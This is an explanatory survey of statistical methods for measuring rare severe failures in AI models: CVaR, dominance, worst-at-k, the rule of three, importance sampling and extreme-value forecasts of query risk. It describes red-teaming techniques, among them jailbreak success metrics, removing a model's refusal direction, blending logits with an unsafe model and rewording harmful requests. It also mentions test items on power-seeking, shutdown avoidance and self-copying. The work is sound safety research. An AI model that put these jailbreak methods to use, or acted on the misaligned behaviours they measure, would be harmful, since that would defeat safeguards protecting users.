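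The choice of share can also reverse a ranking. If training halves B's failure rate to 0.05%, its mean falls to 0.05, half of A's. Over the worst 10% of runs, B then has a CVaR of 0.5, compared with 1 for A. Both have a CVaR of 1 over the worst 5%, but over the worst 1%, B's rises to 5 while A's stays at 1. Someone who picked the share after seeing the results could make either model look safer, so evaluators should set it beforehand or publish CVaR for several shares.

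### Comparing whole tails

Some pairs of models can be ranked without choosing a share. One model first-order dominates another if, at every threshold of harm, it is no more likely to cause at least that much harm. Its performance profile then never falls below the other's. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is more likely to cause some harm and B is more likely to cause a lot.

Second-order dominance is a weaker condition, requiring only that one model's CVaR is no higher than the other's for every share from 0 to 100%. In the original example, A meets this condition because its CVaR is lower than B's for every share below 10% and equal to B's from there on. Anyone who considers each extra unit of harm at least as bad as the one before should therefore accept A over B. Once B's failure rate is halved, neither model dominates, and the decision again depends on how much weight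 someone gives to the extreme tail.

Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) applied these comparisons to language models in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*. Full dominance is hard to establish from a finite sample, so they measured how far each pair of models departed from it and ranked the models accordingly. In one experiment, they combined eight automatic measures of how well 12 models had followed 5,000 instructions. Flan-T5 ranked near last by dominance but sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure of how often a model beats the others. The win rate counts a narrow defeat and a disastrous one equally, so it doesn't reflect how bad Flan-T5's worst answers were.

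Another common shortcut is to subtract the standard deviation from the mean score, but Nitsure and colleagues note that this can contradict second-order dominance. Suppose one agent always earns $0, and another earns $10 in a tenth of its runs and $0 in the rest. The second agent never earns less than the first, but its mean is $1 and its standard deviation is $3, so it scores −2 and the first scores 0.

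The models in that experiment are now long out of date, and the method can hide how severe a disaster is. To combine measures with different scales, Nitsure and colleagues replaced each result with its percentile among the results of all models. The worst answer then ranks just below the second-worst, even if it did a thousand times as much damage.

### How often the tail changes a ranking

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, used CVaR as the main score for 11 language models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Each model answered 901 socially sensitive prompts once. Three AI judges assessed every answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims, and the researchers combined the judges' scores into one number h between 0 and 1 for each kind of harm. They then calculated a total risk for the answer:

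risk = −[ln(1 − h₁) + ln(1 − h₂) + ln(1 − h₃) + ln(1 − h₄)]

The logarithm stretches the top of the scale, so an answer with 0.99 for one kind of harm and 0 for the other three has a higher risk (4.6) than an answer with 0.5 for all four (2.8). Without the logarithm, nearly all models had almost the same CVaR, because their worst answers scored close to the upper limit of 1. The table shows six of the models.

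| Model | Mean risk | CVaR, worst 5% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.29 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 5.73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro but a higher CVaR, so which model looks safer depends on the measure. The evidence for the difference in their tails is weak, because the worst 5% of answers to 901 prompts is about 45 answers, and the 95% intervals overlap heavily (3.30 to 4.25 for Claude and 3.15 to 3.83 for Gemini).

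This is also the only disagreement among the 55 pairs of models. Abhishek and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 means identical rankings) between CVaR and another average, the mean of a combined harm score. They present gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat as a case where CVaR would reverse a decision, but those two models rank seventh and eighth on both measures, and the interval for the difference in their CVaRs includes zero.

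*SHARP*'s abstract reports that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in their tails, but the published model-level figures don't show this. Among models whose means are within 10% of each other, the CVaRs differ by at most 13%. Across all 11 models, the highest mean is nearly 14 times the lowest, while the highest CVaR is only five times the lowest.

The choice of judges mattered more than the choice between mean and CVaR. Leaving out the Claude judge or the Gemini judge reversed the order of three pairs of models, but leaving out the GPT judge changed nothing.

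A strong correlation on this test doesn't mean that evaluators can ignore the tail. All 11 models answered the same kind of prompt, and models that often gave mildly harmful answers also tended to give the worst ones. An agent that, like model B, almost never fails but occasionally does something as severe as deleting a database doesn't fit that pattern. The correlation does show that a tail score may add little to a ranking, so evaluators should check how much it adds.

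*SHARP*'s tail scores are more informative than its averages about what goes wrong in severe failures. Llama 3.1 405B's highest average harm score was for unreliable claims, at 0.40, compared with 0.31 for bias. But in its worst 5% of answers, bias contributed 39% of the risk and unreliable claims only 19%, the smallest share of the four kinds of harm. A developer who looked only at the averages might work on factual reliability first and leave most of the severe failures unfixed.

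### Worst-case scores in health and jailbreak tests

OpenAI's HealthBench includes a worst-of-k measure under the name worst-at-k. The benchmark has 5,000 health conversations, and its scores come from criteria that physicians wrote. For worst-at-k, the evaluator collects several answers to each conversation, estimates the expected score of the worst of k, and averages over conversations. If there are n answers to a conversation, sorted from the worst score y₁ to the best score yₙ, the estimate is

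worst-at-k = sum over i of yᵢ × C(n − i, k − 1) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula works because yᵢ is the lowest of k scores when the other k − 1 all come from the n − i higher ones. With five scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the mean is 0.56 and worst-at-2 is 0.42. If every answer either passes or fails, worst-at-k is the same as pass^k.

OpenAI's o3 averaged 0.60 on HealthBench, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Its worst-at-16 score was about a third lower, at roughly 0.40. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) interprets this drop as a sign that good averages hide dangerous weaknesses.

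A large drop from a model's average score to its expected worst score in 16 answers doesn't by itself show that the model has rare severe failures. Suppose a model's answers to a conversation are equally likely to get any score between 0.4 and 0.8. The average is 0.60 and the expected worst of 16 is 0.42, so the score falls by almost a third although no answer is especially bad. The same drop could come from a model that usually does well but occasionally gives lethal advice. Someone has to read the worst answers to tell the two cases apart.

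Worst-at-k still averages over conversations, so if the worst answer's score in one of 5,000 conversations fell from 0.6 to 0, the benchmark score would fall by 0.00012.

OpenAI used a similar measure, goodness@0.1, when it tested its o1 models against jailbreaks in 2024. A jailbreak is a way of wording a forbidden request so that the model complies. For each request, goodness@0.1 is the model's safety score against the 10% of jailbreak techniques that work best for that request. If a model resists 92 of 100 techniques, its average is 92%, but its goodness@0.1 is 20%, because the ten most effective techniques include all eight that succeeded. The lower score is closer to what an attacker could achieve, since an attacker who learns which techniques work will stop using the others.

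Most headline scores are still averages. In 2026, LLMReference's *HealthBench* page, which tracks published results, ranked models by a length-adjusted score. The adjustment reduces the advantage of long answers, but it doesn't show how bad the worst answers are.

### How few runs a tail score rests on

Summaries of the tail use only a small part of the data. The CVaR of the worst 1% of 1,000 runs is an average of ten results. Model B's true CVaR is 10, but a test of that size has a 37% chance of containing no failures, which gives an estimate of 0. It has another 37% chance of containing exactly one failure, which gives the correct estimate of 10, and a 26% chance of containing two or more, which gives at least 20.

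An evaluator would need about 100,000 runs of B to estimate its CVaR with a typical error of 10% of the true value. Estimating B's mean that precisely takes just as many runs, because B's CVaR is a fixed multiple of its mean for any given share above 0.1%. For A's mean, 900 runs are enough. CVaR gives severe failures more weight in the score, but it can't reflect failures that the test didn't find.

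CVaR is also more sensitive than the mean to false alarms. Suppose an AI judge wrongly gives one of A's 1,000 runs a harm of 100. The mean doubles from 0.1 to about 0.2. The CVaR averages only the worst 5%, or 50 runs, so it triples from 1 to about 3, and A looks worse than B, whose true CVaR is 2. Those 50 runs are few enough for a person to check before anyone publishes the score.

The maximum also tends to rise with the number of runs. For model B, the chance that the maximum is 100 rather than 0 is 9.5% in 100 runs, 63% in 1,000 runs and almost 100% in 10,000 runs. A developer who tests more thoroughly will therefore tend to report a worse maximum for the same model, which discourages thorough testing. Worst-of-k avoids this because k stays the same however many runs there are. If one developer has 1,000 runs and another has 10,000, both can estimate the worst of 100 with the HealthBench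 formula. The maximum is still useful for finding the run that most needs investigation.

### Testing the steps that lead to the worst runs

Complete runs are an inefficient way to study rare severe failures, because most runs go well and provide little information about failures. Bourigault and colleagues propose Tail-Influence Sampling, a method for tests in which the evaluator can restart the system from any point.

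Suppose a tool gives an agent a wrong value in 1% of runs, and the agent does 100 units of harm in 10% of those runs. The agent's overall failure rate is 0.1%, the same as model B's. In 1,000 complete runs, the agent gets the wrong value only about ten times and does harm about once, so the typical error in the estimated failure rate is as large as the rate itself.

If an evaluator can restart the agent just after the tool returns a wrong value, they could instead use 770 samples to estimate how often the tool does this and 230 to estimate how often the agent then fails. Multiplying the two probabilities gives an estimate of the failure rate with a typical relative error of about 42%. The CVaR of the worst 5% is a multiple of that rate, so its estimate has the same relative error.

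Tail-Influence Sampling automatically decides how to divide samples among the situations in a task with many steps. The evaluator first takes a small pilot sample from every situation the agent can be in and uses it to build a rough model of the task. The method then calculates how much the random outcome in each situation affects the estimated CVaR. If σ is the standard deviation of that effect and n is the number of samples from the situation, the situation adds about σ²/n to the squared error of the estimate. The total error is smallest when each n is proportional to σ, so a situation with three times the σ of another gets three times as many new samples.

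Bourigault and colleagues tested this on CliffWalking, in which a program must cross slippery ground beside a cliff, by estimating the average score in the worst 10% of runs. For the same number of simulated steps, the method's average squared error was 76% lower than when they used complete runs, and 41% lower than when they sampled each situation according to how often the program reached it.

Results were mixed for language models that answered a multiple-choice question and then repeatedly reviewed their answer. With six calls to the model per run, the basic method was less accurate than sampling every situation equally for two of the six models. If the pilot misses a rare outcome, the method gives too few samples to the situation that produces it.

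A safer version bases half of the allocation on how often the system reaches each situation. In the largest of these tests, its squared error was 6% to 9% of that from equal sampling, and it was the most accurate method for five of the six models.

On a set of financial questions, focusing on the tail gave no advantage, and a version that used influence on the mean was more accurate in 15 of 16 comparisons. Each situation usually had the same influence on the CVaR as on the mean, which happens when failures are rarer than the chosen share. Bourigault and colleagues therefore suggest calculating both kinds of influence from the pilot and focusing on the tail only if the two differ enough.

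The language-model tests drew from fixed sets of recorded responses, so they measured accuracy for a given number of samples but not the cost of running the models live. The method also requires restarting from the same point repeatedly. An evaluator can give a model the same question and draft answer as often as needed, but may be unable to restore a live website or an email account to its state just before an agent's mistake.

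## How can testers estimate a failure rate too low to observe directly?

Restarting an agent just before a likely mistake helps only testers who know where its mistakes begin. Many safety tests end without a failure. The true failure rate may still be above zero, but a test without failures limits how high it can plausibly be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs contain no failures is (1 − p)^n. To find an upper bound on p, the tester looks for the value at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

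(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 runs without a failure, the bound is about 0.3%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure, or 4.6 million for 99% confidence. If one of the three million runs fails, the 95% bound rises to about 1.6 in a million.

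The bound limits how high the failure rate could be but doesn't estimate the rate itself. A system that never fails would pass a test of three million runs, and a system that fails once in ten million runs would pass it about three times in four. The Clopper–Pearson interval, the usual exact method for putting limits on a proportion, has the same problem. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the interval's lower limit is trivially zero when the sample contains no harmful outputs.

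Estimating a failure rate takes far more runs than showing that it is below some limit. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that ordinary sampling needs about ten million runs to estimate a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. That many runs would produce about 100 failures on average.

### Repeated prompts and related runs

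The rule of three applies to independent runs, and a test can contain far fewer of those than its total number of runs. Suppose a tester picks 300 prompts at random from everything users send, runs each one 10,000 times, and sees no failures. Those three million runs support a bound of one in a million for the average failure rate on those 300 prompts. But if 1% of all prompts caused a failure every time, there would still be a 5% chance that none of them was among the 300. The guaranteed bound for users' prompts in general is therefore 1%, the same as if the tester had run each prompt once. To support a bound of one in a million for all prompts, the tester would have to draw three million prompts independently and run each once.

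Small changes in wording can greatly change the failure rate. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had the AI model Grok-3 reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1.3 in ten million chance of answering one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, so three million runs of the original wording would probably have produced no failures. For one of the rewordings, the estimate was 28%.

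Direct sampling confirmed the general pattern. On a subset of 100 requests, with 100 runs each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their most dangerous rewordings.

Runs can depend on each other because they share software or data. Suppose an agent's three million runs come in batches of 100 that share a file of notes, and a bad note makes the whole batch fail. The test then has only 30,000 independent results, and the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 10,000. This bound covers only failures that the judge would recognise.

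In a conversation, each reply also depends on the ones before it, so *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) treats a whole conversation as one run. Its system, C3LLM, links prompts with similar meanings in a network and draws each conversation at random from that network. In one version, the next prompt moves closer to a harmful goal if the model answered the last one and further away if the model refused. A judge counts the conversation as a failure if any reply gives away the harmful content.

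Because the conversations are independent, C3LLM can put Clopper–Pearson limits on the failure rate. For example, if 80 out of 100 conversations turned harmful, the 95% interval would run from about 71% to 87%. For the worst model, the lower limit reached 70%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova Premier were the safest models, and Mistral-Large and DeepSeek-R1 were the riskiest.

These failures are not rare, because the prompts come from a network built around harmful goals. The limits apply to conversations C3LLM draws this way, and different prompts or paths would give different limits. *Lumos* (2025), a language for specifying such tests, also relies on independent samples from a stated distribution.

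### Importance sampling step by step

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making failures more common in the test and then correcting for the change. The tester

1. chooses an altered distribution in which failures happen more often,
2. draws n runs from it,
3. gives each run a weight, which is its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the altered one, and
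4. adds up the weights of the failures and divides by n.

If p(x) and q(x) are the original and altered probabilities of a run x, and h(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Suppose 0.1% of the requests to an office agent are ambiguous instructions to delete files, and the agent deletes the wrong files in 2% of those cases. If it makes no other serious mistakes, its failure rate is 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002, or one in 50,000. A test of 1,000 ordinary requests has a 2% chance of including a failure.

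The tester instead makes half of the 1,000 requests ambiguous deletions, and the agent fails in about ten of them. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, because such requests are 500 times as common in the test as in ordinary use. The estimate is 10 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.00002, which is correct. Its typical error is about 31%, and ordinary sampling would need about 500,000 runs to be as precise.

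The correction works because a run x appears in the test with probability q(x) and is weighted by p(x)/q(x). The q(x)s cancel, so each possible failure contributes p(x) on average, as in ordinary sampling. This requires q(x) to be above zero for every run that could fail. To compute the weights in this case, the tester also has to know how often real users make ambiguous requests.

### Finding a failure is easier than measuring its rate

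In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) applied these ideas to programs that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated human body upright. They counted a collision with a wall or a fall as a failure. The median humanoid program fell once in 110,000 attempts, so even 300,000 ordinary attempts, about as many as its training used, would have had a 6.5% chance of showing no falls.

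Earlier versions of each program had failed much more often during training. Uesato and colleagues used those failures to train a second network that predicts how dangerous a starting position is. To find a failure, they drew many starting positions at random, ran the program only from the one with the highest predicted danger, and repeated this until the program failed.

They estimated the failure rate with importance sampling. They sampled each starting position in proportion to its normal probability times the square root of its predicted failure rate, so a position with 100 times the predicted failure rate came up ten times as often as it otherwise would. If the predictions are right, this choice minimizes the estimate's error. The table shows how many attempts each task took for the estimate to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

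| Task | Ordinary testing | With the danger predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find a driving failure (median program) | 1,000 | 5 |
| Estimate the driving failure rate | 11,000 | 750 |
| Find a humanoid failure (median program) | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the humanoid failure rate | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Finding a fall within 33 attempts mostly reflects how good the search is, so it doesn't mean that the program falls once in 33 attempts. The search can succeed by hitting the same weakness every time, but an estimate has to include every important kind of failure in the right proportion. That is why the predictor reduced the number of attempts needed to find a humanoid failure about 3,000-fold, but the number needed to estimate the failure rate only 34-fold.

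Testers need failure rates to choose between systems, though finding the failures may be enough to fix one. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid program. After 500,000 ordinary attempts, 36 had never failed, so the researchers could not rank those versions from the results. Using importance sampling, they picked a version at least three times as reliable as they would have expected from choosing among the 36 without it.

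### Tiny language models with known rates

To check an estimate of a very low rate, researchers need to know the true rate. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used language models with one, two or four layers, which were small enough to run 4.3 billion times. As a harmless stand-in for failure, they used cases where the model's top choice for the next token was one particular token. The inputs were random strings of eight kinds, such as Spanish words or pieces of computer code, and the true rates were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

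Each estimation method could use about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to produce most of these outputs even once. The baseline was therefore a single estimate, chosen to fit all target tokens as well as possible. Wu and Hilton tried two forms of importance sampling. One samples individual input tokens more often if they push the model towards the target. The other changes an input one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that work together.

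Another method doesn't need to find a single input that produces the target. It splits the model's internal state in each run into two parts, then combines the first part from one run with the second part from another. This turns 65,000 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target. It is accurate only if the two parts are independent.

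The table gives the typical factor by which each method was wrong, calculated from the published squared errors.

| Method | One-layer model | Four-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Best single guess | 13 | 14 |
| Recombining internal states | 7 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 4 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, one change at a time | 6 | 5 |

Even the best method was therefore typically wrong by a factor of four or five after its estimates had been corrected. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known rates of other target tokens, partly because many of the raw estimates were zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a tester would not normally know any true rates to fit the formula to. Without the formula, they found that importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest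 outputs because it found no input that produced them. Recombining internal states avoided the zeros but tended to give rates that were too high, especially for the rarest outputs.

Parulekar and Liu propose reaching the rare output in stages. The method starts with many internal states, keeps those closest to producing that output, makes varied copies of them, and repeats. If a tenth of the states pass each of six stages, the estimated rate is 0.1^6, or one in a million. The method's estimates were less biased than recombination's. Under a score that weights overestimates and underestimates about equally, it did better on two of the three models and tied on the third. Recombination did better under scores that penalize underestimates heavily, because its errors were mostly overestimates. A safety team that would rather have a false alarm than miss a danger might prefer recombination.

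### Harmful answers from chat models

Angell and colleagues estimated the query risk of full-length answers, which is the probability that a model answers a particular prompt harmfully. They tested five models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters (two Llama models, Qwen2.5-7B, Olmo-3-7B and Phi-4) on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

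Angell and colleagues used an unsafe version of the model as the altered distribution. They made it by partly removing the pattern of internal activity that leads the model to refuse. They then sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

These weights can vary enormously because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If the unsafe version is 5% more likely to produce each of 200 tokens, it is about 17,000 times as likely to produce the whole answer. To limit this variation, Angell and colleagues could blend the two models' probabilities or have the original model generate everything after the first few tokens. The two probabilities for those later tokens are the same and cancel out. They tuned these choices on a tenth of the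 requests.

The paper compares its results with a baseline of 10,000 ordinary answers per request. Importance sampling came as close to this baseline as ordinary sampling did, with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples, and could estimate risks of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The paper reports the errors in graphs, as the average logarithm of the ratio between the estimate and the baseline, and gives no single summary figure.

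Angell and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline is weak at such low rates. If a request has a true risk of one in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that none of 10,000 answers will be harmful, and the comparison leaves out requests with no harmful answers. For the requests that remain, the baseline would overstate a risk of that size by more than half on average. The agreement between the estimates and the baseline is therefore much better evidence that the method works for risks of one in 1,000, where 10,000 answers would include about ten harmful ones. Angell and colleagues also use their estimates to forecast the risk of unseen prompts, which is a separate problem.

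Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, used a trend line instead of weights. They took Qwen 3 4B and a version of it that no longer refuses, and blended the two models' scores for each possible next token. A setting α controls the blend, with 0 giving the unsafe version and 1 the original. They measured how often each blend complied with a harmful request, and found that the logarithm of this rate fell roughly in a straight line as α increased. If the blend complied 10% of the time at α = 0.5, 1% at 0.6 and 0.1% at 0.7, extending the line to α = 1 would give an estimate of one in a million for the original model.

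The 30-fold reduction in runs is for a narrower task than estimating that rate. Pernice and Aranguri took requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100, and tested how well each method could separate those the model would answer at least once in 100,000 runs from the rest. Their score is the chance that a request from the first group gets a higher estimate than one from the second. The trend line matched ordinary sampling on this score with up to 30 times fewer runs. But the score would be the same if every estimate were ten times too high, so it shows that the method ranks requests well without showing that its rates are accurate.

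The trend line also beat importance sampling, although the samples in that comparison came from the unsafe model without the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues had used. Pernice and Aranguri caution that the straight line is only an empirical pattern and may not hold elsewhere. Small errors in the measured rates matter because the line extends so far beyond the data. In the example, if the measured rate at α = 0.7 were 0.15% instead of 0.1%, the estimate at α = 1 would rise to about 2.6 in a million.

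### Measuring 99.999% reliability

Kim and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often models make ordinary mistakes in school arithmetic. They turned nine word problems into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, giving about 100,000 versions of each. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b with little reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Each model answered the same question several times, and they counted a failure if its most common answer was wrong.

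The failures clustered around particular numbers. In a problem about juggling balls, roughly 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Kim and colleagues therefore had a program learn which values to test. It starts by drawing all values equally often, then makes the values that appeared in failures more common, and repeats this ten times. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, this doesn't require access to a model's internals.

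Uniform sampling makes every version of a problem equally likely. Importance sampling typically needed about 2 to 17 times fewer runs than uniform sampling to produce a confidence interval of the same width. The largest reduction was 156-fold, for Gemini on one template with 16 answers per question. There was almost no reduction on another template, where Gemini failed 2.6% of the time and the failures were more spread out. Most estimates had a standard error of around 1% of the estimated rate.

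On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed 0.0254% of the time and Qwen 0.0614%, a difference too small to detect with a benchmark of a few hundred questions. Both rates are well above the 0.001% that "five nines" (99.999% reliability) allows. Some combinations of model and template had no failures in a million samples, and for these Kim and colleagues give a 99% interval from 0 to 0.00053%. The upper limit is 5.3 divided by the number of samples, a stricter version of the rule of three. This meets the five-nines standard, but it comes from counting clean samples, because the program needs at least one observed failure to learn where failures occur.

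To save computing time, Kim and colleagues stored 16 to 40 answers to each question and drew the million samples from those, instead of generating a new answer each time. The limit therefore applies to the stored answers, and new ones could fail somewhat more often.

### When the altered distribution misses a kind of failure

Importance sampling can seriously underestimate the failure rate when the tester doesn't know about a fault. Suppose the office agent also mishandles requests to share a document, and the tester is unaware of this. These requests make up 1% of the total, and in 2% of them the agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person. This adds 0.0002 to the failure rate, so the true rate is 11 times the tester's estimate of 0.00002.

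Half of the tester's 1,000 runs are ambiguous deletions and half are ordinary requests, so only about five involve sharing a document. There is a 90% chance that none of those five fails. The estimate then stays near one in 50,000, with a reported error of about 31%, because that error is calculated from the variation among the failures in the sample. If one of the five fails, it has a weight of 2, and the estimate is about 100 times as high. The estimate is right on average over all possible tests, but too low in nine out of ten. If the tester had left out sharing requests, the estimate would be too low every time.

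Repeating an estimate may not reveal that it is too low. Parulekar and Liu found that their method gave similar results each time for the same target token, but some of its estimates were far too low. They traced the low estimates to a poor fit between the real internal states and the distribution they had assumed, so drawing more samples from that distribution would not have helped.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge the danger but argue that even an imperfect search is an improvement, because ordinary testing on a realistic budget would often find no failures. They trained their predictor on weaker programs, so it tends to overestimate danger rather than miss it, and in the humanoid test it predicted higher failure rates for unfamiliar starting positions. They also checked their estimates against up to 20 million ordinary attempts. That check is the best evidence that they missed no major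 kind of failure, but few testers could run that many attempts, and those who could would not need the estimate.

Finally, they suggest running ordinary sampling alongside importance sampling and using the ordinary estimate if the ordinary sample includes at least several failures. This at most doubles the computation. But it would rarely help in the office test, because 1,000 extra ordinary runs would have only a 20% chance of including even one failure of either kind.

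Kim and colleagues drew 10%, 30% or 50% of their samples from the original distribution and the rest from the altered one. With a 10% share, no sample's weight can exceed 10, which limits how much a single unexpected failure can distort the estimate. They also repeated each test 100 times and reported only the settings in which the 99% intervals contained the true rate at least 98 times. They could do this because their stored answers let them calculate the true rate almost exactly. A tester working with a new model couldn't tell which settings to leave out.

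A tester can still limit how high the rate of failures missed by the altered distribution may be. In the office test, the 500 requests that were not ambiguous deletions came in their usual proportions. If none of them failed, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/500, or 0.6%, for all other kinds of failure. The tester could then report a rate of about one in 50,000 for wrong deletions and up to 0.6% for everything else. That upper bound is 300 times the rate for wrong deletions, and lowering it to the same level would take about 150,000 ordinary requests without a failure.

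## Can the worst failures in deployment be predicted from a smaller test?

A tester can learn more from a test without failures by measuring how close each prompt came to causing one. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 harmful requests. That result is more reassuring if the highest query risk among them is one in a billion than if it is one in 500. Jones and colleagues use the highest query risks in a small test to forecast the highest among far more prompts. Their method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima and minima.

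### Why maxima follow their own distributions

The average of many independent results usually comes close to a normal distribution, even if the single results look nothing like one. The highest result behaves differently. For the highest of n results to be at most x, every one of them has to be at most x, so

P(highest of n ≤ x) = F(x)^n

where F(x) is the chance that a single result is at most x. When n is large, this depends almost entirely on the upper tail. If 1% of results exceed x, for example, the chance that none of 1,000 results does is only 0.004%.

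Suppose the chance of exceeding x is e^(−x), which is an exponential tail. One result in n then exceeds ln n, and the chance that the highest of n is at most ln n + y is

(1 − e^(−y)/n)^n

As n grows, this approaches e^(−e^(−y)), the Gumbel distribution. Each tenfold increase in n moves the distribution up by about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) without changing its shape.

Other tails can lead to other distributions. According to the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, if suitably rescaled maxima settle into a fixed shape, that shape must be Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull. This is because the highest of a million results is also the highest of 1,000 group maxima, so the final shape has to stay the same when maxima are taken again, and only these three do.

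The tail index, ξ, distinguishes the three shapes. It is zero for Gumbel, positive for Fréchet (very heavy tails) and negative for Weibull (tails with a hard upper limit). The table covers only results above a high threshold and shows how far above it the rarest ones are. All three tails have the same scale at the threshold.

| Tail index | Distance that one in 10 exceeds | One in 1,000 | One in 100,000 |
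|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 11.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 61 | 630 |

### From query risks to a forecast

A query risk can't exceed 1, so a straight line through the highest risks would soon reach impossible values. Jones and colleagues avoid this by converting each query risk p into a score that has no upper limit:

score = −ln(−ln p)

A risk of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 10,000 has −2.22, and 50% has 0.37. The forecast then takes five steps. The tester

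1. draws m prompts at random from the kind expected in deployment,
2. estimates the query risk of each and converts it into a score,
3. ranks the prompts, so that the highest score marks the level that roughly one prompt in m exceeds, the second-highest the level that two in m exceed, and so on,
4. fits a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithms of those shares, and
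5. extends the line to a share of one in n and converts the score there back into a probability.

Suppose the highest query risk is one in 1,000,000 among 1,000 prompts and one in 10,000 among 10,000 prompts. The score has risen by 0.41, so −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it reaches 6.1 and then 4.1, which gives a forecast highest query risk of about 0.2% among 100,000 prompts and 1.7% among 1,000,000. If the risk instead kept rising a hundredfold with each tenfold increase, it would reach 1%, then 100%, then 10,000%, which is impossible.

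Even if the line were exactly right, the forecast would be very uncertain, because the highest risk among a million prompts depends on which prompts users happen to send. In this example, there is a 63% chance that the highest risk exceeds 1.7%, and the middle 90% of possible values runs from 0.7% to 8.8%. The forecast also depends on how accurately the risks are measured. If the highest risk among the 10,000 prompts had been one in 3,000, the forecast for a million would be 6.8%.

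The same line can give the share of prompts above any level of risk. In the example, about one prompt in 24 billion has a query risk above 50%. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of n prompts once. This chance can be high even if every query risk is low. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million risk, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

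The theorem doesn't guarantee that the scores will have a Gumbel tail, since it allows two other shapes. Jones and colleagues motivate assuming a Gumbel tail by analogy with how regularly a model's prediction error falls during training. The accuracy of their forecasts is a stronger argument for the assumption.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiments, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that doesn't refuse requests wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, instead of the probability of harmful answers in general.

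They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up an assistant for a job such as sales or medicine. For each prompt, they measured how likely the model was to pick the misaligned answer to two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

The table gives the typical factor by which the forecasts were wrong, calculated from the average logarithmic errors. The alternative method fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, so its forecast depended mostly on ordinary prompts.

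| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Normal curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 47 | 235 |
| Share of prompts on which the key word is likely | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence | 19 | 330 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned answer | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Share of system prompts that make a misaligned answer likely | 11 | 12,500 |

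Using only the ten most extreme prompts gave better forecasts in every row. The difference is greatest for the shares, because slightly underestimating the highest risks means hugely underestimating how many prompts exceed a high threshold. The line's errors were also safer, since it underestimated the highest probability of the harmful sentence 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal curve.

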